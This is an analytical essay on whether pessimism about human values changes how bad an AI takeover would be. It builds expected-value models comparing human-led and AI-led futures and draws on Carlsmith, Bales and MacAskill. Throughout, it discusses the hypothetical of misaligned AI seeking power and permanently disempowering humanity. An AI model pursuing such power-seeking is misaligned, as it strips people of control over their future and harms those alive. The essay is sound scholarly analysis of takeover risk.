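# Does pessimism about humanity change how much losing control to AI would matter?

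## What does it mean to say that losing control to AI would be bad?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the wishes of the people who built them. Prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have warned that advanced AI could endanger humanity's survival, and most of the debate since has been about how likely that is. How bad a takeover would be is a separate question. The answer depends on what would happen to the people alive at the time and, in the long run, on how the future that the AI systems would make compares with the one that people would otherwise have made.

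Suppose two people agree that the chance of an AI takeover is 20%. The optimist expects that people will build a very good civilisation if they keep control. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that factory farming condemns tens of billions of animals a year to lives of misery, and the pessimist expects the same thing on a larger scale. Both could lose their lives or their freedom in a takeover, so they have equal reason to fear it on those grounds. In the long run the pessimist seems to have less to lose, but this pessimism is only about what humans would do with the world, and an AI might run the same farms or worse ones.

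### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" for cases where AI systems themselves seize power and humanity loses power as a result. A small group that used AI to rule everyone else would also disempower humanity, as would a world that AI had made too complicated for anyone to understand or steer, but Bales counts neither as takeover.

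The AI in these scenarios is usually "misaligned", which here means that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects other definitions, including one from Richard Ngo and Bales on which goals are misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. If "misaligned" meant "undesirable", a future under misaligned AI would be bad by definition, which would leave little to compare. It would also be unclear which humans' perspective mattered. Unintended goals could be monstrous or nearly harmless. Thorstad's example of a slightly misaligned system is one that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea.

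"Loss of control" is a looser term than "takeover". Bengio and colleagues' 2026 AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), uses it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition leaves open whether the outcome is good or bad. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) illustrates this with a two-by-two table based on whether people control a very powerful AI and whether the AI is aligned. In one cell, people have lost control and the AI still improves human welfare.

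Disempowerment needs dividing too, and Bales distinguishes three forms of it:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has power over the team, but with the players' consent and for their benefit, so the coach does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life: to get food and shelter, form relationships and do things that matter.
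- Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

These do not always occur together. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth and flourishing on it while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galactic civilisation there. Nobody in this scenario need go hungry or take orders, but humanity has no say in nearly everything that happens. Disenfranchisement matters most for the long run because it determines who shapes the future. The influence humanity would lose may or may not have been worth having, since disenfranchisement would rule out influence through democratic consultation as well as through the whims of a single human dictator. Bales mostly leaves aside how undesirable such losses would be.

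Extinction is also distinct from disenfranchisement, because humans could survive an AI takeover, and an asteroid could kill everyone without any AI involvement. But Bales notes that disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity survives would no longer be making the decisions. Extinction, in turn, would almost always end human influence.

### The catastrophe premise

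*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known argument that AI threatens humanity's future. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become possible to build powerful AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of objectives; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

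Only the last of the six premises, which Thorstad labels Catastrophe, is a claim that anything of lasting value would be lost. The first five are predictions about technology, incentives and power, and a reader could accept them all without thinking the outcome bad. Carlsmith gave Catastrophe a probability of 95%, conditional on the other five, and remarked of it, "I haven't thought about this one very much". The first five probabilities multiply to about 5.4%, and the sixth lowers the total only to about 5.1%. (Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.) The 95% is the probability that the loss would be catastrophic, not an estimate of its size, which is what the optimist and the pessimist disagree about.

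Carlsmith considers whether the premise might be false because the AI's future would be good. Intelligent minds might tend to arrive at similar goals, or the AI systems that displaced us might be conscious and happy, or partly aligned. Thorstad, whose own objections are to other parts of the argument, lists more reasons the premise might be false. Creating happy people might not make the world better, our descendants might suffer, or whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. A low opinion of people's future weakens the premise just as a high opinion of the AI's does, but Carlsmith says much less about it in his short discussion. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) does consider the human side. It reports that researchers tend to regard a takeover as an ethical catastrophe, but it also warns that AI which reliably obeyed people would give its controllers a concentration of power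 that plausibly no human can be trusted with, so avoiding a takeover would not by itself secure a good future.

The claim also depends on what "existential catastrophe" means. The term covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Carlsmith borrows the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who deliberately left open how to measure potential, and Carlsmith shows that two ways of measuring it both have problems. If potential is the value of the best future still open, then a totalitarian regime or a hostile AI might not count as a catastrophe, because either could still choose to bring about a wonderful future, even though it won't. If a catastrophe is instead a drastic fall in the *expected* value of the future, meaning the average over the ways things might go, weighted by probability, then nobody can call an event a catastrophe without saying what the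 future was worth before it.

Carlsmith leaves this unresolved, but it explains how the pessimist can sound inconsistent without being inconsistent. A takeover would permanently end the possibility of people building something magnificent, but the expected loss might still be small if they were never likely to build it.

### What an asteroid leaves behind, and what a takeover leaves

Human extinction and AI takeover are very different events for the long run, though they are often listed together among the worst risks. Suppose an asteroid kills every human. To think this would be bad for the distant future, it seems enough to believe that a future with civilisation is better than one without it.

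The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), argues that even this is too hasty. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop a civilisation. If all life on Earth ended, there would still be roughly an even chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. If those replacements were as good as we would have been, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. MacAskill presents these estimates as guesses, but they show how much of the usual case against extinction rests on the assumption that no other civilisation would replace ours.

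An AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own, replacing the one under human control. Calling the takeover bad in the long term therefore means judging that the AI's civilisation would be worse than the human-controlled one. A general preference for civilisation over emptiness is not enough to support that judgement. But an AI that destroyed humanity and broke down soon afterwards would leave much the same emptiness as an asteroid that wiped out humanity.

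MacAskill expects most readers to judge the AI civilisation worse, and uses this to challenge a common kind of scepticism. Some people think we can't predict whether one future with civilisation will be better than another, and conclude that they should focus on making sure there is a civilisation at all. By that reasoning, they have no long-run case for preventing a takeover. If they can rank the AI's future below ours, they need a reason for refusing to compare, say, a century dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. One possible reason is that all human-led futures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI's. MacAskill replies that human-led futures probably differ enormously in value, so some may be little or no better than an AI's.

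### A scale for comparing futures

Comparisons like these need a scale, on which an empty universe has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. *No Easy Eutopia* describes the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Values in between are defined by gambles. For example, a future has value 0.1 if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Futures worse than an empty universe have negative values. Some moral views can't easily be put on any such scale, though many can.

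Someone who is pessimistic about humanity will put the 99.99th percentile lower than an optimist does, so "a tenth of the best feasible future" will mean something different to each of them. They have to agree on what 1 stands for before they compare numbers.

The long-run stakes of losing control to AI are H minus A. H is the expected value of the human-led future, in which people, or successors they choose, keep control. A is the expected value of the AI-led future that follows a takeover. Pessimism about people lowers H, but its effect on the difference depends on whether the same reasons also lower A.

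Writers often treat A as roughly 0 from the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, groups human extinction and misaligned AI takeover together as "roughly zero-value futures", and Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* suggests that people often use "existential catastrophe" to include disempowerment by a "valueless superintelligence". This simplifies MacAskill's comparison between the importance of surviving and that of flourishing afterwards, but here it would assume half the answer. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a technical supplement to the series, concedes that from many perspectives the value of a takeover is very unlikely to be exactly 0. It also describes a case where A is negative although nobody suffers, because the AI spreads worthless structures through regions of space that aliens would have put to good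 use.

Neither H nor A includes the harm, above all deaths, that a takeover would do to people now alive. That harm must be counted separately, and the optimist and the pessimist can agree about it completely. MacAskill adds that special obligations to the present generation, which do not depend on how the distant future goes, generally strengthen the case for preventing catastrophe.

### Three kinds of pessimism

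"Pessimism about humanity" runs together at least three beliefs, and they bear on H and A in different ways.

One form of pessimism is about people's values. It holds that people given power over the future would use it badly, or at least far less well than they could. Someone can believe this without being misanthropic. MacAskill expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one even if humanity avoids catastrophe, but he allows that it could still be wonderful by present standards. People with different moral outlooks can also share this pessimism. *No Easy Eutopia* points out that pro-life campaigners, environmentalists, socialists and many religious believers each have grounds to see the present world as a moral catastrophe, though they disagree about what the catastrophe is.

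Another kind of pessimist thinks people's values are decent enough but doubts that anyone's values steer events. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this could happen without a takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, people lose their means of controlling those institutions, until they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Somebody who expects this will give H a low value however kind people are, because the future would be human-led in name only.

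The bleakest belief is that the future would be worse than nothing, so that H is below 0. Someone might believe this because they expect vast suffering, or because they think no amount of happiness makes up for suffering. A person can think very poorly of human values without believing it, since a squandered future may still be better than nothing. This belief also separates the asteroid from the takeover more sharply than the other two do. If H is below 0 and nobody would replace us, the asteroid prevents something bad. A takeover is an improvement only if the AI's future would be better than ours, and someone who expects a terrible human future can still expect AI to produce a worse one.

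## How does pessimism about people enter the calculation?

Let p be the probability that people keep control of the future. Leaving aside catastrophes other than takeover, the expected value of the future is

pH + (1 − p)A

If p rises by one percentage point, the first term increases by 0.01H and the second decreases by 0.01A, so the future improves by 0.01(H − A). This is true whatever the starting value of p, so two people who agree about H and A should place the same long-run value on one percentage point of safety, even if one puts the chance of takeover at 5% and the other at 50%.

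Pessimism about people therefore affects the value of that point only through H − A. Five invented forecasts, on the same scale as before, show how widely that effect can vary.

| Forecast | H | A | Stakes (H − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Doubts people only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Doubts people and AI for the same reason | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Thinks people would do worse than AI | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
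| Expects both to be terrible, AI more so | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

Someone who is pessimistic only about people objects to something peculiar to humans, perhaps tribalism, and sees no reason to expect it in an AI. Compared with the optimist's, their H is a quarter as large and their stakes are only a seventh as large.

Now suppose the complaint applies to any civilisation. A person might think, for example, that whoever runs the future will neglect most of what matters. This divides both H and A by four. H is still eight times A, as it is for the optimist, but the stakes fall to a quarter. If the same reason also divides the payoff of every other long-run project by four, preventing takeover keeps its rank among them. It becomes less valuable only relative to projects that help people now.

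Considering only the long run, a person who thinks people would do worse than AI should count a one-percentage-point reduction in takeover risk as a loss of 0.0005. But the most pessimistic person in the table has more to lose from a takeover than anyone except the optimist.

Pessimism therefore lowers the stakes only if it lowers H by a larger absolute amount than it lowers A. This usually favours the view that pessimists have less to lose, because the optimist's A is only 0.1. It can fall by at most 0.1 before the AI-led future becomes worse than an empty universe, while H can fall much further. A steep loss of faith in people would leave the stakes unchanged only if the reasons for it also made the AI-led future actively bad.

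### Multiplying survival by quality

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two factors. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. His illustrative numbers, which are close to his own views, are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, so the future has an expected value of 8% of the best feasible one.

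Removing the risk of catastrophe would raise that from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the future that follows survival, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

Most of that ratio comes from pessimism about the surviving future. If both factors were 80%, ensuring survival and perfecting what follows would each gain 16%. If Flourishing drops to 10% and the other factor stays at 80%, the gain from ensuring survival falls to 2%, while the gain from perfecting what follows rises to 72%. Pessimism about what people will do therefore makes it less valuable to keep them in control and more valuable to change what they do with that control.

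The result does not depend on thinking catastrophe unlikely. Perfecting the surviving future offers the larger gain whenever Surviving is a higher number than Flourishing, so with Flourishing at 10% the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 90% to reverse the order. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, tried a forecast close to that limit in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate. John supposed a 90% chance of doom and a best attainable future 1,000 times better than the default one. Preventing doom would then multiply the expected value of the world by 10. Getting on track for the best future would multiply it by 1,000, even with the 90% risk still in place. (John's own figure was 100, but both multipliers should start from the same baseline.)

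Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, asked why surviving on the default path should mean losing the thousandfold improvement forever. Later generations might achieve it themselves. That possibility is a good reason to doubt a low forecast, but the forecast should already account for it, since H includes whatever later generations would correct.

All these ratios measure how much there is to gain, not how easy any of it is to gain. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his own position is that it is uncertain how tractable improving the future is.

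### What changes when takeover is not worth zero

The product of Surviving and Flourishing has no term for A. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell explain why in the technical supplement to the series. They count anything that all but guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive, and they put the classic AI takeover in that category. They would count a takeover that led to a somewhat better future as survival with low Flourishing, which they admit is unintuitive.

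They considered separating human-controlled futures from the rest instead, but found the boundary too blurry. The simple product would also no longer work, because a future without human control would not have a value near zero. They even think some people should try to raise the value of futures in which humans have lost control.

If we keep MacAskill's numbers, treat the whole 20% risk as a risk of takeover, and add the missing term with A set at 0.05, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 9%. Removing the risk raises it to 10%, a gain of 1 percentage point rather than 2. Perfecting the human-led future still gains 72 points. The ratio of the two gains doubles from 36 to 72 because preventing a takeover gains only the difference in value between the two futures, and the AI-led future is already half as good as the human-led one.

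A is now a third thing to improve, alongside takeover risk and H. On these numbers, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0005, raising H by 0.01 is worth 0.008, and raising A by 0.01 is worth 0.002. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill listed corresponding aims: making human-controlled futures more likely, making them better, and making AI-controlled futures better. He added a fourth, ensuring that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all, and pointed out that most AI safety work does not serve this aim, because a takeover would leave intelligent AI in existence.

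Setting A to zero can also give the value of preventing takeover the wrong sign. For the gloomiest forecaster in the table, H is −0.2, so an A of zero implies that takeover would be an improvement. With A at −0.5, preventing takeover is worth a great deal. MacAskill and Trammell avoid the problem by assuming that Flourishing is positive. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* critiques the series and raises a similar objection to another of its models. That model calculates the value of the future by multiplying factors between zero and one, so the result can never be negative.

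### Existential impact and trajectory impact

The idea that the quality of the future might matter as much as survival predates this debate. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that what matters most is the general trajectory along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a narrower rule, Maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

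*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, argues against Maxipok by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. An action that changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ changes the expected value of the future by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first part, the action's existential impact, is the good it does by making catastrophe less likely. The second, its trajectory impact, is the good it does by improving the future if no catastrophe happens.

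The paper uses the example of a world government to illustrate the conflict. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century, and a strong world government would eliminate it. But the government would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. The government's existential impact is +0.01K₀ and its trajectory impact is −0.05K₀. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though it makes the future about 4% worse overall.

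An optimist and a pessimist can agree about that example, because K₀ multiplies both parts and doesn't affect which is larger. Their comparisons differ when the danger is a takeover. The formula gives catastrophe a value of zero, but a takeover has value A, so K₀ in the first part has to become H − A, as in the stakes formula. Suppose the world government prevented a 1% risk of takeover. For a pessimist with H at 0.1 and A at 0.05, its existential impact would be 0.0005, against a trajectory loss of 0.005. An optimist with H at 0.8 and the same A would compare a benefit of 0.0075 with a loss of 0.04. Both would still reject the deal, but the harm is ten times the benefit for the pessimist and about five times for the optimist.

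### Would only survival matter?

Maxipok would be right if futures came in only two kinds. *Beyond Existential Risk* traces this view of the future to Bostrom and calls it Dichotomy, the claim that whatever we do, the future's value will almost certainly be either near zero or very high. If futures within each group also differ little in value, an action can do much good only by making a future in the good group more likely.

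Takeover would not matter more to a pessimist if middling futures were very unlikely. Suppose H is 0.1 and A is 0. An H of 0.1 would then have to mean roughly a 10% chance of a superb human-led future and a 90% chance of a nearly worthless one. Preventing a takeover would still gain 0.1. The nearly worthless human-led futures would also be existential catastrophes, so "only survival matters" would cover stopping people from wasting the future as well as preventing takeover and extinction.

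Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who works for Forethought, uses a similar forecast in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*. It assumes a 10% risk of extinction and, if we survive, a 10% chance of a near-best future, with every other future 1% as good. If a near-best future is worth 1, survival has an expected value of 0.109, and the extinction risk reduces expected value by 0.0109. Lowering the chance of a near-best future given survival by about 1.2 percentage points would reduce it by the same amount. (The post gives 1.9%, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) Almost all the value in this forecast comes from near-best futures, yet most of the possible gain comes from improving the future if we survive, rather than from preventing extinction.

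*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three ways to defend Dichotomy. One is Bostrom's suggestion that many civilisations, once they are good enough, would gradually approach the best possible path. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the world. The future would then depend on the dictator's preferences, and the dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out.

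Another defence holds that value has an upper limit. Few people would trade a future in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy, free lives on a restored Earth for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of anything better. This suggests that such a future is already close to as good as a future can be. If so, most surviving civilisations might end up near the limit. But the limit would need to be low enough for most of them to reach and still well above the world we have now. Even then, there does not seem to be a matching limit on how bad a future can be, so bad futures could still differ enormously.

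The remaining defence is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost any other, which would make everything else close to worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position on this. Dostoevsky described a few seconds of happiness during his epilepsy as worth ten years of life, which suggests that the best experiences are vastly better than ordinary ones. But people's sense of brightness or loudness grows only with roughly the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure behaves similarly.

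Even if the thousandfold gap is real, different groups might divide up the resources of space. If the groups that use them in the best way control 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value, which is the kind of middling future Dichotomy rules out. This seems to me the paper's strongest argument, since it works without settling what is valuable. The paper also argues that anyone who gives some weight to both Dichotomy and a smoother spread of futures should expect a mixture of the two, which is not dichotomous. It concedes an exception if the best futures would be far better in a dichotomous world, because those futures could then dominate the average.

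One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the paper, roughly accepts Dichotomy but also rejects the strict form of Maxipok. The commenter objects that the paper conflates the strict form with a looser rule of thumb, which may be useful even if the strict form is false. The objection is fair up to a point. A rule of thumb can have exceptions, but someone with a low H should expect more of them, because each percentage point of survival probability adds less value.

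Trajectory impact must also last to matter in the long run. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that changes to values and institutions would fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that whoever first settles a star system might be able to defend it forever. The paper judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in.

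### A world that needed saving

So far H has been the average over all the ways a human-led future might go. But efforts to prevent a takeover make a difference only in worlds where one would otherwise have happened, and a human-led future in those worlds may be worse than average. MacAskill credits Trammell with the point that a world that comes close to catastrophe is probably badly coordinated or badly run in other ways too.

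Their supplement gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it faces a 2% risk of catastrophe, and its future, if it survives, is worth 19% of the best feasible one. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. The averages are the familiar 20% risk and 10% value.

If somebody prevents a catastrophe, the chance that the world was badly run is 0.38 × 0.5 divided by 0.2, or 95%. The expected value of the future saved is therefore 0.95 × 1% plus 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, about a fifth of the original 10%. Eliminating the whole risk would gain 0.38% of the best feasible future, rather than 2%.

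This brings a form of pessimism into the calculation even for people who are fairly hopeful about humanity on average. For takeover, though, the value of the saved world must be compared with A in that same world. If A is 0.05 however the world is run, preventing takeovers on these numbers does long-run harm on average, because it mostly secures futures worth 0.01. But the carelessness that makes a world badly run may also affect the AI it builds. If A is always half of H, preventing a takeover in the average saved world gains just under 0.01. These numbers are only illustrations, but the result depends heavily on whether A is lower in worlds where H is lower.

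How far to adjust also depends on the danger. An asteroid can hit a well-run world as easily as a badly run one, so narrowly escaping one is little evidence of how people would use the future. Narrowly escaping misaligned AI might be stronger evidence, since it could reflect reckless competition or weak oversight. MacAskill and Trammell also point to a related effect, which Thorstad has written about. Preventable catastrophes are most common in worlds where the risk is high year after year, so a civilisation that survives one is more likely to succumb to another.

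MacAskill and Trammell also offer an argument in the other direction. Nobody knows how much an AI can achieve with a given amount of computation. If it can achieve a great deal, dangerous AI will probably arrive sooner, which makes takeover more likely. But each unit of computation could then also produce more of whatever is valuable, so the worlds most in need of saving might have the most to gain. They find this argument less convincing than the case for expecting saved worlds to be worse, but acknowledge that this is debatable.

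### After extinction, someone else may come along

If nobody replaced us after extinction, the loss would be H, regardless of what anyone expects from AI. But MacAskill's rough guesses about whether other species or aliens would replace us imply about a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that nobody would. If the replacements would be as good as we would have been, preventing human extinction saves a quarter of H in expectation, which matches the 75% reduction that Forethought gives as an example.

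If a replacement civilisation and ours would not be equally good, pessimism about people matters again. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a replacement civilisation worth 0.4, so the expected value after our extinction is 0.3. Someone who puts H at 0.8 would then expect extinction to lose 0.5, while someone who puts H at 0.2 should regard it as a small long-run gain. A pessimist whose reasons apply to every evolved species would lower both H and the value of the replacement, just as someone who doubts people and AI for the same reason lowers both H and A.

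Aliens also affect how we measure human success. MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, so they subtract the good that aliens would have done with resources we take. Suppose aliens would otherwise use half of those resources and do as much good with them as we would on average, and that any resources both sides could reach would be split evenly. An expected future that had looked 10% as good as the best feasible one would then be 7.7% as good. The percentage falls because the same amount is subtracted from both futures, and that amount is a larger share of the expected future's value than of the best one's.

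In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen questioned the replacement argument. He doubted that another species would develop the kind of accumulating technological culture humans have, since evolution does not seem to lead to it reliably. If he is right, and aliens are unlikely to arrive, most of the discount disappears. Maxime Riché, who has studied alien replacement, argued that aliens could take most of the resources we would leave, and that we should begin by assuming humanity is a typical civilisation. MacAskill was sympathetic but argued that if people can make humanity's future much better or worse, they should be able to ask whether it is currently heading for something better or worse than a typical civilisation would achieve.

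John then asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting another civilisation take over. Riché didn't think so. Alien civilisations, like ours, would have some chance of building AI with good values, whereas a misaligned AI is the result of a civilisation having already failed to do so. The AI would also probably stop aliens from settling this part of space.

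## Would people with power over the future use it well?

If people keep control and their AI systems do exactly what they want, H depends on what those people want. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill examine this in two Forethought essays. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures would be more than half as good as the best feasible one, and that people could miss that range while building a world they were all happy with. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether people would reach that range anyway. MacAskill bases his low estimate of Flourishing on these two essays.

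### Mistakes that wealth would not fix

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women, punished people cruelly or fixed their rank at birth. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, these practices came from moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources, and often even the victims did not recognise them as wrong. If so, the abundance that AI could bring would not have ended them. Economic growth has arguably made animal suffering much worse through factory farming. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may cancel out most or all of what humans have gained, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

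An optimist can accept this and still expect a rich, free and peaceful civilisation to solve the remaining problems. The essay's test case is "common-sense utopia", a future in which happy, free people live on a restored Earth, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Few people would risk losing it. But total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how much wellbeing they contain, implies that this world is almost worthless compared with a civilisation that fills galaxies with such lives. The residents would have no reason to notice the shortfall, because a bigger population would not make any of them better off.

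Other mistakes could be just as hard to spot. Some people think wellbeing consists only of pleasant experiences, and others think it also requires goods such as knowledge and friendship. They can agree on most policies today, since health and education serve both aims, but a civilisation that could design minds from scratch would have to choose between the two views. It might fill space with minds that feel bliss but understand nothing, a future that the first group would consider nearly ideal and the second nearly worthless.

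It would also have to decide what it owes digital minds. If people own these minds as property, the minds may have much worse lives than they could. If the minds can vote, they may soon outnumber humans and take over most decisions, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. Dividing the stars into equal shares would give a great deal to people who might squander it, while letting people claim whatever they reach first could leave most of space to a few.

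None of these choices is safe on every reasonable moral view. If people chose wrongly, they might not be unhappy enough to notice, since they could engineer themselves and their children to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

### When one flaw is enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, each scored from 0 to 1. A civilisation that scores 0.7 on all ten has a value of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. Scores of 0.9 would raise that to 0.35, and passing 0.5 would require just over 0.93 on every factor. If one factor scores near zero, the value of the whole future is near zero, even if the other nine are perfect.

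The essay models the value of the future as the product of five factors, each with a random score equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, roughly 15 times the average. Individual lives offer some support for the model, because someone who is severely depressed may have a life much closer to the median than to the best, even with money, good health and loving friends.

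Both examples assume that the scores multiply. If the value of a future were the average of its scores instead, the civilisation with ten scores of 0.7 would be worth 0.7. Forecasting can't settle whether a lack of freedom spoils people's happiness or merely subtracts something from a good world, because that is a question about what is valuable.

The random model also assumes that the factors are independent, a factual assumption that looks doubtful. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely than most to divide up space sensibly. If all five scores rose and fell together, the average future in the model would be worth one sixth, more than five times its value when the scores are independent. Real civilisations presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

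### Which moral views make the target small?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few likely futures would be more than half as good as the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if many would. For this comparison, they assume that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those are.

On linear views, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, and few possible futures come close to the best. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A civilisation that used every reachable galaxy could also fall far short. On a linear view, there is some most efficient way to turn matter and energy into value, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. It might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or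 a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If almost everything else is far less efficient, a civilisation that chooses slightly wrongly loses most of the value.

On a linear view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than common-sense utopia. If value instead has a ceiling and common-sense utopia is close to it, people could make a very good future without aiming at anything exotic, and H might be high.

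Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that few views with a ceiling are easygoing. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny compared with that of all alien civilisations. Humanity can then affect only a short stretch of the value curve, which is almost straight if the curve is smooth, so in practice the view becomes linear again.

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, in which case the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it totals the good and the bad separately, limits each total, and then subtracts the bad from the good. If common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the upper limit, then one star system full of misery should get more than halfway to the lower limit. People could then settle all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach, make all but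 one wonderful, and still fall short of half the best feasible value if the last one were full of misery. The total for good things couldn't rise past its limit to offset that misery.

Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this, and gives a view that really is easygoing. But it implies that if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a million galaxies of happiness, adding one common-sense utopia makes the whole future mostly great. And if there is no matching limit on how bad things can get, human extinction may be preferable on this view, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

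These are real problems for easygoing views, but they don't show that those views are improbable. Fussy views also have absurd implications, including the 0.001% gamble. The paper's survey is better evidence that intuitions about common-sense utopia are hard to turn into a tidy theory than that they are wrong.

Someone unsure which moral view is right must also decide how to combine them. Suppose a person gives one-third credence to each of three views. Two put common-sense utopia at 0.8, and the third, a linear view, puts it at 0.0001. A simple average is about 0.53, but this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view, an assumption Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. Around the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe was vastly bigger than they had thought. Under simple averaging, that discovery should have made people care over a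 billion times less about what the linear view implies for choices of a fixed size, such as whether to help a given number of people. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give linear views more weight, which lowers the figure. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a future, and on the credence each moral theory deserves, and still disagree about whether that future achieves half of what was possible.

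MacAskill has since proposed a different view of what the best future would be. According to Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), an experience adds less value the more near-duplicates of it already exist. The best future would therefore contain as wide a range of experiences as possible, rather than repeating the single best life. Dividing up space among groups with different ideals would then lose less value, because each group might produce different kinds of experience. A group that filled the universe with copies of its favourite life would do very badly by this standard.

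Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that no theorist can work out the best future in advance, because people discover what is worth wanting by trying different ways of living and arguing about the results. On this view, variety is a condition for finding value rather than one more quantity to maximise. This is a good reason to distrust any precise value of H, high or low. MacAskill accepts part of this objection. In Forethought's summary of the series, he says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and proposes aiming for a society that keeps its options open and can guide itself.

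### Would reflection bring people together?

A rare kind of future can still be likely if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People might likewise steer towards the best futures if most of those with power arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. (The "right" view can mean the objectively true one or, for those who doubt that one exists, whatever they would conclude after ideal reflection.) A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* were so confident that powerful people would do this that they gave even a global dictator a good chance of creating a mostly great future.

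Today's moral agreement supports them less than it might seem to. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth because these help with almost any aim. Once people have all they can use, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, and they may differ much more about that. Some agreement also reflects pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of.

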